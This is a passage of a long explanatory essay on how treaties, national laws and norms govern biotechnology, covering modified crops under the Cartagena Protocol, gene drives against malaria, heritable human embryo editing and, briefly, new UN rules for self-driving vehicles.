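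The talks collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. According to Farmers Weekly's *Global GMO talks fail* (1999), the draft already left out farm commodities and medicines, but the Miami Group still rejected it as a threat to free trade. Developing countries instead wanted a treaty covering every modified organism and the products made from it. According to SourceWatch's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, African countries led by Ethiopia asked for stricter rules than the EU did. Many of these countries had few laboratories that could test imported seed, and some were home to the wild relatives of major crops.

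The campaign group GRAIN accused the Miami Group of openly putting its commercial interest above health and the environment. That is a hostile account, but the Miami Group's public case was also about trade. The EU had an interest too, because European farmers grew almost no modified crops and lost nothing by keeping them out. edie's *Battle of rhetoric as both EU and US say they want agreement* reports that the EU went into the final round insisting on precaution, and the United States replied that precaution might break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules.

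Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety in Montreal on 29 January 2000, and it took effect in September 2003.

### How advance informed agreement works

The protocol's main rule is advance informed agreement, under which a country must agree before a living modified organism enters it for the first time. The rule applies to organisms meant for release into the environment, such as seed for planting or live fish. The exporter sends the importing government a notice describing the organism and assessing its risks. The government has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide. It can approve the import, attach conditions, refuse, or ask for more information. The exporter may not treat a failure to reply as consent.

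Scientists must assess the risks case by case, and the importing country can require the exporter to carry out the assessment and pay for it. They ask what harm the organism could do to local wildlife, how likely that harm is, and whether it could be managed. Often they cannot say for certain. Cullet explains in *The Biosafety Protocol* that the precautionary principle allows governments to protect nature before the scientific evidence is complete. Under the protocol, a "lack of scientific certainty" about possible harm neither prevents a country from refusing an import nor requires it to refuse.

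Most of the trade falls outside this procedure because far more modified grain is shipped for food, animal feed and processing than for planting, and the protocol requires much less for those uses. A country that approves a crop for its own use must post the decision on a shared website within 15 days, and importers then apply their own laws. Exporters at first had to declare only that a cargo "may contain" modified organisms. This was the last point governments settled in 2000, and Scoop's *Brazil, New Zealand block decision on documentation of GMOs* reports that two exporting members later stopped an attempt to require more detail. In 2006 members agreed that exporters who know which modified crops are in a cargo must name them, while others can still write "may contain". The Western Producer's *New GM label rule fails to please* reports that a Canadian farmers' union complained of loopholes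 and that the grain industry also disliked the compromise.

### The exporters that stayed out

More than 170 countries have joined the protocol, including Uruguay, but the other members of the Miami Group (the United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia and Chile) have not. Brazil, the largest exporter of soybeans, is a member. The United States cannot join because it never ratified the parent convention. The grain industry's reasons for staying out were mainly the costs of testing cargoes and keeping them separate, according to The Western Producer's *Nations resume GMO treaty talks*. An industry consultant cited a Brazilian study that put the extra cost at 5 to 9 per cent of the value of soybeans.

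Their absence weakens the treaty less than one might expect, because importing countries have the right to refuse shipments. A Canadian company that wants to sell to a member country has to meet that country's requirements whether or not Canada has ratified the treaty. Profit therefore gives exporters a reason to follow the rules even when their own countries have rejected them.

Members of the Cartagena Protocol can do little to bring other countries into it. The ozone treaty restricted trade with non-members, while the protocol only requires that such trade be consistent with its aims. A boycott would have been hard to sustain anyway, because many members feed their people and livestock on grain from non-members. In 2004 Philstar's *Long road ahead for Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* warned that non-members would also use regional deals to press members into accepting minimal standards.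 Mexico, which had ratified the protocol, had already agreed with the United States and Canada on lighter paperwork for grain.

### The trade dispute over European approvals

The EU approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. It had a formal approval system, but several member governments blocked applications until stricter rules on labelling and tracing were in place. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO.

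Trade law and the Cartagena Protocol treat uncertainty differently. The WTO's agreement on health and plant safety lets a government restrict imports to protect people, animals or plants, but the restriction must rest on a risk assessment. When the evidence is insufficient, the government may restrict imports provisionally, but it must look for better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. The protocol sets no such deadline, so a country unsure about a modified seed can keep refusing it until an exporter brings new information.

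In 2006 a WTO panel ruled mainly for the exporters, finding that Europe had delayed its decisions without good reason and that bans by six member countries were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether modified crops are safe, or whether Europe could demand approval before sale. It also declined to take the Cartagena Protocol into account, because the protocol did not bind all WTO members and none of the three complaining countries had joined. By staying out, the exporters had kept the treaty from being used against them in the only forum that could authorise trade penalties.

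The exporters won the case but gained little of what they wanted. Europe resumed approvals, mostly for imported food and feed. A 2015 law then let EU countries ban the growing of modified crops for reasons other than safety, and more than half of them did. European farmers still grow almost none. Trade law could make officials process applications, but it couldn't make shoppers or farmers want the crops. Europeans accepted modified crops when they had a commercial reason of their own, as with soybeans, which Europe imports in large quantities because its livestock farmers need cheap protein.

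### Gene-edited crops in 2026

Gene editing has made the old definitions harder to apply. Tools such as CRISPR cut DNA at a chosen place, and the cell's repair of the cut can switch off or slightly alter a gene without leaving any DNA from another species. The resulting plant may be identical to one that arose by natural mutation. Argentina decided in 2015 that gene-edited plants are not modified organisms if they contain no new combination of genetic material, which is the protocol's test. Brazil, Japan and India have since exempted many of them, and China has simplified its approvals. England's new system took effect in November 2025. In the United States, a court struck down a broad exemption in December 2024, so the Department of Agriculture had to return to older rules.

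Europe at first took the opposite approach. In 2018 its highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fall under the full law on modified organisms. The EU's new law, whose terms negotiators settled in December 2025, largely reverses this. Plants that could also have come from nature or ordinary breeding will be exempt from most of the requirements, and only their seed will need a label. Other edited plants stay under the older law, as do plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or to produce insecticides. Organic farmers may not use any gene-edited plants. The law allows two years before the new rules apply.

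Supporters of the change argued that European plant breeders were falling behind, and that Europe needed crops that withstand drought and require fewer chemicals. Opponents feared that patents would make small breeders dependent on large companies and that shoppers would lose the ability to choose. This time, profit and fear of rivals have both pushed governments towards similar, though looser, rules, even though no treaty required them to. A country gains more from exempting a crop if its trading partners exempt it too, so this is partly a coordination game.

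### How a gene drive spreads

An animal usually passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half of its offspring. With a gene drive, more than 90 per cent of offspring inherit the chosen trait, according to GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026). In the usual design, the inserted DNA carries the instructions for a CRISPR cutting tool. When a mosquito inherits the drive from only one parent, the tool cuts the matching place on the chromosome from the other parent. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap, so nearly all the mosquito's eggs or sperm carry it.

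A short calculation shows how much difference this makes. Let *p* be the share of chromosomes in the population that carry the drive, and *c* the share of attempts at copying that succeed. If mosquitoes mate at random, a proportion *p*² inherit two drives and pass one to all of their offspring. A proportion 2*p*(1 − *p*) inherit one drive and pass it to a share (1 + *c*)/2 of theirs. Adding these together gives the drive's share in the next generation:

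*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + *c*) = *p* + *cp*(1 − *p*)

For an ordinary gene, *c* is zero and the share does not change. If *c* is 0.9, mosquitoes with one copy pass the drive to 95 per cent of their offspring. A drive that starts on 1 per cent of chromosomes is then on more than 99 per cent after ten generations, which malaria mosquitoes can complete in about a year. Real drives would spread less smoothly because mosquitoes have to travel, the genetic change may weaken them, and mutations can make some chromosomes resistant to cutting.

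Some drives would make mosquitoes unable to transmit malaria. Others would reduce their numbers, for example by making females infertile. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London reported that a drive of the second kind had wiped out caged populations within 7 to 11 generations. No one has yet released a gene-drive mosquito in the wild.

A gene drive spreads by itself, which makes it cheap but also makes consent difficult. A country that releases one could protect its neighbours at no cost to them, but they would also be exposed to any harm and might not consider the release a benefit. The Cartagena Protocol's advance informed agreement procedure was written for shipments with a sender and a recipient. If a modified organism may cross a border unintentionally, the protocol requires the country where the release happened to notify and consult its neighbours, but it gives them no clear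 veto.

### The conditions set in 2018

In November 2018, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Egypt and agreed on conditions for releasing organisms with gene drives, including experimental releases. Under the agreement, governments should take a precautionary approach and consider a release only after a case-by-case risk assessment and with safeguards in place. Where appropriate, free, prior and informed consent should also be "sought or obtained" from the Indigenous peoples and local communities that a release might affect.

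More than 160 campaign groups had called for a moratorium two years earlier. Afterwards both they and the researchers presented the decision as a success. The wording allowed this because it can be read strictly, as barring any release without consent, or leniently, since "sought" requires only asking. Decisions of this kind carry less legal force than the treaty, and they do not bind the United States.

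African governments pushed for some of the strictest rules on modified crops in 1999, but in 2018 many of them argued against a ban on gene drives. Their view of precaution seems to have depended on what they stood to gain. Modified maize from abroad had mainly offered them risks and a dependence on foreign seed, whereas a gene drive against malaria might save their citizens' lives. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children.

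### Target Malaria and the halt in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria is a non-profit research consortium led from Imperial College London. Its core funding has come from the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving. Its partner in Burkina Faso, a public health research institute, joined in 2012 and spent years recording which mosquitoes lived where, according to Springer Nature Research Communities' *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*. The consortium planned to work up to a gene drive in stages. It released sterile modified males in one village in 2019. The next stage was a strain that produces almost only male offspring but carries no gene drive, so the modification dies out.

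Target Malaria reports that two national agencies and an ethics committee had approved the second stage by July 2025, and that the villages concerned had agreed. On 11 August its researchers released about 16,000 of these males in the village of Souroukoudingan, according to *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025). A week later the authorities sealed the project's facilities. On 22 August the country's military-led government announced that it had stopped all of Target Malaria's work and would destroy the remaining samples. Teams sprayed the village with insecticide to kill the released mosquitoes, according to *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025). The halt also disrupted the plans of researchers in Uganda.

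Kupferschmidt describes a disinformation campaign before the raid and says the government cited a lack of public support. According to TechStory, a local coalition that monitors biotechnology in Burkina Faso had raised objections different from the rumours, calling the project opaque, risky and dominated from outside. The North Africa Post's *Burkina Faso grounds Gates-backed mosquito project amid sovereignty, ethics row* also presents the halt as a dispute about sovereignty. The government had already built much of its appeal on resisting Western influence, so it had a political reason to halt the project regardless of the mosquitoes' effects.

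### The votes in Abu Dhabi and Yerevan

Two months later, the debate continued at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and non-profit groups. At its congress in Abu Dhabi in October 2025, members rejected a moratorium on the genetic engineering of wild species and adopted a policy on synthetic biology, a broad term for redesigning organisms. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology* reports that observers took the result as support for judging each use separately. In its *IUCN WCC 2025 Outcome Statement* (2025), the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research welcomed the vote because it allowed research to continue. Neither decision binds governments. Non-profit groups had campaigned on both sides, so the vote did not simply set them against commercial interests.

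Governments had been loosening their approach too. In 2024 the members of the biodiversity convention welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives and ordered a plan to help poorer countries use and regulate synthetic biology, but did not explicitly continue a regular review of new developments in the field. In *COP16*, Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024) called the outcome "disappointingly hollow". They write for Third World Network, a non-profit that has long advised developing countries on biosafety.

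The disagreement continued at preparatory talks in Nairobi in the summer of 2026. Third World Network, in *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026), wanted the plan to focus on regulation and on who pays if something goes wrong. The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity (IIFB, 2026) asked for free, prior and informed consent and pointed out that many wild species are sacred to the communities it represents. Delegates sent a draft full of disputed passages to the main conference.

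That conference, in Yerevan, Armenia, ended on 31 October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reports that members adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of living modified organisms, but it mentions no moratorium. Delegates spent much more of their time on money. According to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), a fund set up to collect payments for genetic resources, and to share them with the communities that look after nature, was nearly empty after two years. Companies that profit from those resources are supposed to contribute but are not required to.

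### Whether a charity wins consent more easily

Supporters of Target Malaria have a good argument that the absence of profit matters. Farmers may have to buy modified seed again every season, but a successful gene drive would spread by itself, and nobody could charge the people it protected. Companies therefore have little reason to develop one. Supporters add that refusing gene drives does harm. The Ghana Report's *IUCN Abu Dhabi Congress Sets New Course* quotes a campaigner named Djibo, who said after the vote in Abu Dhabi that malaria kills a child in Africa nearly every minute.

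Opponents answer that money is only one way to have power over people. They argue that a foundation chooses which solution to fund, that Africans cannot vote it out, and that it would not have to live with the consequences if the experiment went wrong. The field also has some commercial interests. When experts on synthetic biology met under the biodiversity convention in 2026, one declared a patent on gene-drive technology, although the Convention on Biological Diversity (2026) judged that the expert could still take part objectively.

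The record so far favours the opponents in this argument. The absence of a profit motive did not secure consent for Target Malaria in Burkina Faso. The project had no product, held every permit it needed and had spent more than a decade in the country, yet it lost permission within days. Public institutions developed Golden Rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, to prevent blindness and death in children, and its inventors arranged for poor farmers to use it without paying royalties. Greenpeace and local farmers' groups opposed it anyway, and in 2024 a Philippine court revoked its permit. Oxitec, a company, has been releasing modified mosquitoes in Djibouti since 2024 with the government's support. LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* announced further research there in October 2026. The comparison with Target Malaria is imperfect,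 because Oxitec's insects carry no gene drive and the Gates Foundation has supported its malaria work, but a profit motive did not prevent Oxitec from gaining consent.

Local control may matter more than profit. In Tanzania, scientists at the Ifakara Health Institute have been developing gene-drive mosquitoes that cannot pass on malaria, and researchers at a national conference in June 2026 called the technology promising, as allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) reports. A project is harder to call foreign when local people build it, even if some of the money comes from abroad. But the governments of Tanzania's eight neighbours would have to live with a release that only Tanzanians had approved.

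## Editing genes that children inherit

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that the change passes to later generations. Unlike a gene drive, which passes to nearly all of a mosquito's descendants, an edit to a human embryo would spread only as fast as any other human gene. But it raises a similar problem of consent, because the people who would carry it do not exist yet. Most governments with a policy on the subject forbid using it to start a pregnancy. No inspectors check these bans across borders, and a country that dropped its ban would face no trade restrictions. Even so, only three children are known to have grown from edited embryos. This makes heritable editing a good test of whether a norm alone can sustain a rule on a powerful technology.

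### How it differs from treating a patient

The gene-editing treatments now in use change somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction. American regulators approved the first one based on CRISPR, a sickle cell treatment called Casgevy, in 2023. Doctors take blood-forming cells from the patient, edit them in a laboratory and put them back. A faulty edit may harm the patient, but the patient's children will not inherit it.

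To make a heritable edit, a clinic would inject the editing tool into an egg during in vitro fertilisation (IVF), or into the one-cell embryo soon afterwards. If the edit worked, every cell in the child's body would carry it, including eggs or sperm. One injection could in principle remove a disease from a family permanently, but a harmful mistake could also be permanent. Gene therapies for patients routinely cost millions of dollars each, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), but Lucas Harrington, a scientist who later co-founded an embryo-editing company, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

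### What can go wrong in an embryo

The standard tool, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA, and early human embryos repair such cuts badly. Base editing nicks only one strand and chemically changes a single DNA letter. Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, compared the two methods in Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University, using embryos not intended for pregnancy. They targeted one gene that affects cholesterol and a pair that affects haemoglobin.

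In 23 cells from embryos treated with Cas9, the team found 119 chromosome breaks. Twenty-five were at the intended targets, and another 18 were near places whose DNA resembled one of the targets. The two targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 cells from base-edited embryos. But none of the 19 embryos that received the base editor as RNA, which the cell has to use to make the protein, got past the first few cell divisions. When the team injected the finished protein instead, 8 of 25 embryos reached the later stages.

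Base editing still produced mosaic embryos, in which only some cells carry the edit. The team found mosaicism at the cholesterol gene in seven of the nine embryos where they could compare individual cells. These embryos had copied their chromosomes before the injection, so the editor had four copies of the gene to change and often missed some.

A clinic can't easily screen out embryos in which some cells lack the edit, because it can remove only a few cells without damaging the embryo. If a fifth of an embryo's cells lack the edit and the clinic tests five at random, all five will look correct about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Real tests may be even less reliable, because they usually sample the outer layer of cells, which becomes the placenta. In 2020 a commission of the American national academies and Britain's Royal Society found it "difficult to envision" a way to check every cell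 before pregnancy.

### National bans and the Oviedo Convention

Governments began banning heritable editing long before anyone could do it well. Germany made it a crime in 1990. In 1997 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* for signature in Oviedo, Spain. Article 13 permits changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to alter the genes of descendants. Even a perfectly safe edit to an embryo would therefore violate the ban.

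Armenia became the 30th country to ratify the Oviedo Convention in October 2025 (Council of Europe, *Armenia becomes the 30th state to ratify the Oviedo Convention*, 2025). France, Spain, Switzerland and Turkey are also members. Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden signed but never ratified. Britain did not sign because it found the rules on embryo research too strict, and Germany did not sign because it found the protection of patients who cannot consent too weak. Both countries ban heritable editing under their own laws. No country outside Europe's human rights system has joined, so the only binding international treaty on heritable editing does not bind the United States or China.

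National laws reach much further. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found that 96 had relevant policies. Of these, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and none expressly allowed it. There was no comparable agreement about laboratory research. The Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* reports that 11 of the 96 countries permitted editing embryos in the laboratory, 23 prohibited it, six had unclear rules and 56 had none.

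The law professor Gary Marchant also concluded that no nation allowed heritable editing, according to The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024). South Africa has since become a disputed case. Its 2024 research guidelines set conditions for heritable editing, which Baylis and a colleague argued amounted to permission. But lawyers disagree about whether the country's health law forbids heritable editing anyway.

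### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team used CRISPR-Cas9 to disable a gene called CCR5 in their embryos. HIV usually enters cells through the protein this gene makes, and people who lack the protein because of a natural mutation rarely catch the virus. The team wanted to make healthy children resistant to HIV for life. Editing was not needed to protect the embryos from the father's infection, because clinics already do that by washing the sperm.

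Twin girls were born in 2018, and a third child followed. Neither twin received the natural mutation. One twin had changes in both copies of the gene. The other had changes in only one copy, so she probably gained little protection. The data also suggested mosaicism, in which cells in the same person carry different edits.

The public learned of the experiment on 25 November 2018, when *MIT Technology Review* reported on documents it had found in a Chinese register of clinical trials. The Associated Press reported the births within hours. He Jiankui had already recorded promotional videos, and three days later he defended the work at an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. Several American scientists had heard about his plans beforehand. Some later said they had advised him against it, but none had alerted the public. Scientists who broke the 1970s halt on recombinant DNA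 would have had to publish to get any credit, and He Jiankui also came forward partly because he wanted recognition. A private clinic with paying customers would have no such reason to do so.

China's official response changed quickly. The *People's Daily* website published an article celebrating a breakthrough and then removed it, while more than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the work. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. It also convicted two collaborators. *Build-A-Baby*, published by Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, reports that the three had forged ethics documents. State media reported that the court found they had acted for fame and profit.

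Prosecutors had to use a general offence because China had forbidden heritable editing only in guidelines, which *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes as less enforceable than laws. China's civil code of 2021 now requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest. A change to the criminal law the same year closed the gap by making it an offence to implant an edited embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. China's leaders imprisoned a scientist who was ahead of the world, though they would have had a reason to protect him if fear of rivals had governed their policy. Foreign condemnation may have influenced them as much as principle did.

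### A moratorium or a pathway

Almost everyone in the debate that followed agreed that nobody should repeat the experiment yet, but they disagreed about what to commit to next. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* reports that the Hong Kong summit's organisers judged the risks too great for clinical trials but wanted to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them.

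In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries published a call for a moratorium in *Nature*. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, who helped develop CRISPR editing, and David Liu, whose laboratory invented base editing. Under their proposal, which needed no treaty, governments would publicly promise to allow no clinical use of heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave about two years' notice, discussed the plan with other countries, weighed the ethics as well as the science, and established that its own citizens broadly agreed.

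The leaders of the American academies and the Royal Society preferred that a commission set scientific standards first. Even signers of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA disagreed. Paul Berg signed the call for a moratorium, but David Baltimore, who had chaired the summit, had deliberately kept the word "moratorium" out of its statement because he thought it too rigid for a changing science. Critics pointed out that a moratorium would not have stopped He Jiankui, who ignored existing rules, and might be hard to lift.

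Supporters of the moratorium replied, with good reason, that scientists who write standards for how to proceed are already assuming that someone should. He Jiankui had defended his project by citing a 2017 report in which the American academies said that trials might one day be permissible under strict conditions. Publishing conditions can therefore encourage someone who is willing to exaggerate how well he meets them.

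The commission's position ended up close to that of its critics. In its 2020 report, it found that no method was ready and wanted to limit any first use to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no chance of having a healthy child who was genetically their own. The organisers of the next summit, in London in 2023, concluded that neither the evidence on safety nor the public debate was complete.

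### The World Health Organization's framework

The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee within weeks of the news from China, and in 2019 its director-general asked regulators everywhere not to allow further clinical work for the time being. In July 2021 the committee published a framework advising governments on how to supervise every kind of human genome editing. The committee worked through hypothetical cases, such as a clinic that offers heritable editing to foreign patients, and recommended an international register of trials and a confidential way to report suspected wrongdoing.

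None of this is binding, so a government can ignore the framework without penalty, and a scientist who wants to hide an experiment can leave it off the register. The WHO's member countries have the power to adopt binding regulations on this subject but have not used it. He Jiankui registered his trial only when it was well under way. The channel for whistle-blowers might have been more useful, since several people knew about the project and had nowhere obvious to report it.

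These aims are modest partly because countries differ over what they want to prevent. In *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*, Rosemann, Balen and colleagues (2019) identified differences in values and health care around the world as a central problem for international rules.

### What American law forbids

Canada has the simplest kind of ban. Its law, quoted in *Human germline genome editing is illegal in Canada*, makes it a crime to knowingly alter an embryo so that descendants can inherit the change, with a maximum penalty of ten years in prison.

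The United States has no such law. Since 2015, Congress has included in each year's spending bill a provision of about a hundred words that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any proposal for a trial that would use edited embryos. A company cannot lawfully begin a trial without going through the FDA, so it cannot lawfully start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A separate provision from the 1990s denies federal money to research that creates or destroys embryos, but it does not stop privately funded laboratories from editing them.

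The ban disappears if Congress leaves those words out. A House subcommittee left them out in 2019, but the full committee restored them within weeks, with support from both parties. Some supporters wanted to protect embryos for religious reasons, while others feared a new eugenics or thought the technique unsafe. Such a coalition can survive a change of government, but it might lose those who object on safety grounds if the technique becomes safe.

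### Companies that want to edit embryos

In 2025 several companies began to say openly that they wanted to develop heritable editing. According to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*, Preventive, which Harrington co-founded, had raised almost $30 million, reportedly from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and his husband. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, says he also invested. Preventive is a public benefit corporation, so it can pursue a social purpose while making money for its owners. It says it wants to find out whether editing can safely spare families from severe disease.

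The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive was considering work in countries with looser rules, possibly the United Arab Emirates. In the survey by Baylis and colleagues, that country was one of five whose bans allowed exceptions. NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies* reports that Preventive denied working towards a gene-edited baby and said it was doing only preclinical research.

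Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur once briefly linked to He Jiankui, co-founded a company first called Manhattan Project. She told NPR (2025) that ending genetic disease was as significant a mission as the science behind the original Manhattan Project. The company stopped work at the end of 2025 after a dispute between its founders, and in March 2026 Tie launched Origin Genomics in New York. The new company announced that it would operate only in the United States, under independent ethical review. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, a hostile account from a campaign group, says that Tie hopes to get around the federal restrictions through state "right to try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that by September Origin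 Genomics was testing its gene-repair methods on cells and arguing that the benefits would outweigh the risks.

Few of the likely customers would need the treatment these companies describe. Two parents who each carry one faulty copy of a gene usually have a one-in-four chance of an affected child, so a clinic can test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing is clearly better only when every embryo would inherit the disease, as happens when both parents have it. An analysis cited by Undark, which covered 19 disorders, estimated fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. At a hypothetical but generous price of $100,000 per family, a dozen births would bring in $1.2 million. Investors who put in $30 million for a financial return must expect a larger market.

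At a 2025 meeting organised by the Berkeley Genomics Project, a non-profit that promotes human genetic engineering, the biologist Max Berry argued that embryo editing is "only for enhancement" and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Another company, Bootstrap Bio, has made intelligence part of its pitch. Traits like intelligence depend on very many genes as well as upbringing, so experts doubt that editing could give parents the enhancements they want.

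### The call for a ten-year halt

In May 2025 three societies for cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. They argued in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) that nobody could make it safe within a decade and that there was no compelling medical need for it. They called for stronger laws and for institutions to deny money, equipment and academic credit to anyone who went ahead. That November, after the news about the companies, they condemned "premature, profit-driven attempts" in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*.

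Both sides have a profit motive. The alliance represents more than 400 organisations, many of them companies that treat patients by editing somatic cells. The alliance warned in its declaration that a premature attempt to edit embryos could damage trust in the whole field, and these companies would lose a great deal in a scandal. The societies may well believe their ethical case, but their members also have a commercial reason to support it.

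The Columbia results came out as a preprint in June 2026 and in *Nature* that September. Researchers in China had used base editing on embryos since 2017, but Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, said in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work in American academic laboratories, and that Egli's team may have broken it. Egli denied that the work opened the way to enhancement, saying the toxicity his team had found would be unjustifiable without a medical need. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, defended laboratory research of this kind but wanted at least a temporary moratorium on pregnancies. The national laws make roughly the same distinction between research and pregnancy.

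The Broad Institute, a non-profit research centre in Massachusetts where scientists developed base editing, also has some of the most practical power over the companies. It licenses the technique on the condition that no one uses it on the human germline. A company that wanted to do so would need to use a different tool or work in a country where the institute has no patent. The restriction would end when the patents expire.

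### The case for permitting it, and the case against

The best candidates for editing are couples who cannot otherwise have a healthy child of their own. They are rare in the United States, but the 2020 commission thought there might be thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa whose children would all have sickle cell disease. For those families, a single cheap injection could do more good than a treatment costing millions that never reaches their country. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, would start with such couples. If the method proved safe, she would consider extending it to women who produce too few embryos to discard any.

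Opponents reply that these couples have other choices, including adoption and donated eggs or sperm. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research centre, objected in 2018 to describing embryo editing as disease prevention, because an embryo is only a possible person and the parents could decide not to create one. It said editing would satisfy a wish for a genetically related child, much as infertility treatment does. The council still concluded that heritable editing could be acceptable if it served the future child's welfare and did not deepen social disadvantage.

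Opponents also object that the child cannot consent, but no child consents to its genes, including one who inherits sickle cell disease. Follow-up is a more serious problem, because nobody can fully establish that an edit is safe without following edited people, and probably their children, for decades. Those people would be research subjects who had never agreed to take part, and they could refuse.

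Ben Hurlbut of Arizona State University expects that many parents would use genetic enhancement reluctantly. He imagines a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and feels obliged to change a child's skin colour. Parents might feel the same pressure to enhance a child's intelligence if other families were buying it. Fear of rival families could then make everyone spend money without leaving anyone further ahead.

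### Norm or lack of opportunity

Legislators in the 1990s banned heritable genetic changes because of ideas about human dignity and memories of eugenics, not because nobody could make such changes yet. They were not responding to a failed experiment or to an industry that wanted clear rules. But a ban on something nobody can do is easy to pass, so the early laws show little about what governments would have given up for these beliefs.

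That excuse became weaker in 2018, when He Jiankui showed that a modest team could edit an embryo and bring about a birth. Many fertility clinics have the basic equipment, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has repeated what he did. Other scientists held back mainly because of the danger to the children and the certainty of disgrace, and after 2021 scientists in China also faced prison. Refusing to take such risks with a child is itself a strong norm in medicine.

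The norm is against unsafe heritable editing, however, so it weakens as the technique improves. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* found that most statements by expert groups opposed heritable editing "at the current time". The calls for a moratorium in 2019 and 2025 also had time limits. Only the Oviedo Convention and some national laws reject the practice however safe it is. Britain has relaxed even this stricter norm once. In 2015, after years of public consultation, it made mitochondrial donation legal for families with a clear medical need. The technique replaces an egg's faulty mitochondria, which carry a little DNA of their own, so a daughter can pass the change on to her children.

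The timing of investment also suggests that the norm had faced little commercial pressure before 2025. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who edited embryos in an Oregon laboratory before joining a biotech company, told Undark that in six years he had seen no sign of anyone pushing the technique towards clinics, and then several companies appeared in 2025. They appeared once better editing tools had made a product imaginable. Governments have had little reason to break the norm either. A country that edited embryos for intelligence would wait some twenty years for results and might get none, so Harari's imagined race with North Korea has not begun.

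For now, Preventive and Origin Genomics behave as if the norm still matters. Both say they aim to spare families from severe disease, and Origin Genomics promises independent ethical review. Bootstrap Bio's pitch about intelligence suggests that some companies don't feel bound by the norm. The Stanford law professor Hank Greely doubts that the habits of Silicon Valley suit this work, because "the things you are breaking are babies", as he told Stein (2025) in *The quest to create genetically modified babies is getting a reboot*. Public opinion may not restrain the companies. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, yet in 16 of them majorities also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. If a company could show parents a healthy edited child, many of them would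 probably set aside any objections to the research.

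## Self-driving vehicles

Companies that build self-driving vehicles want governments to agree on rules, because a car designed for one country may be illegal in another, whereas companies that hope to edit embryos would gain if national bans weakened. On 24 June 2026 governments adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body. Dozens of countries develop vehicle standards there with car makers and technology companies. All the major car markets backed the rules, including the United States, China and the European Union (EU), according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

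The rules cover vehicles that can do all the driving, at least under certain conditions. Some of these cars drive themselves on motorways but can prompt the person inside to take over. Others are robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The rules leave out driver assistance, in which a person has to supervise the car all the time.

### Two treaties for two ways of approving cars

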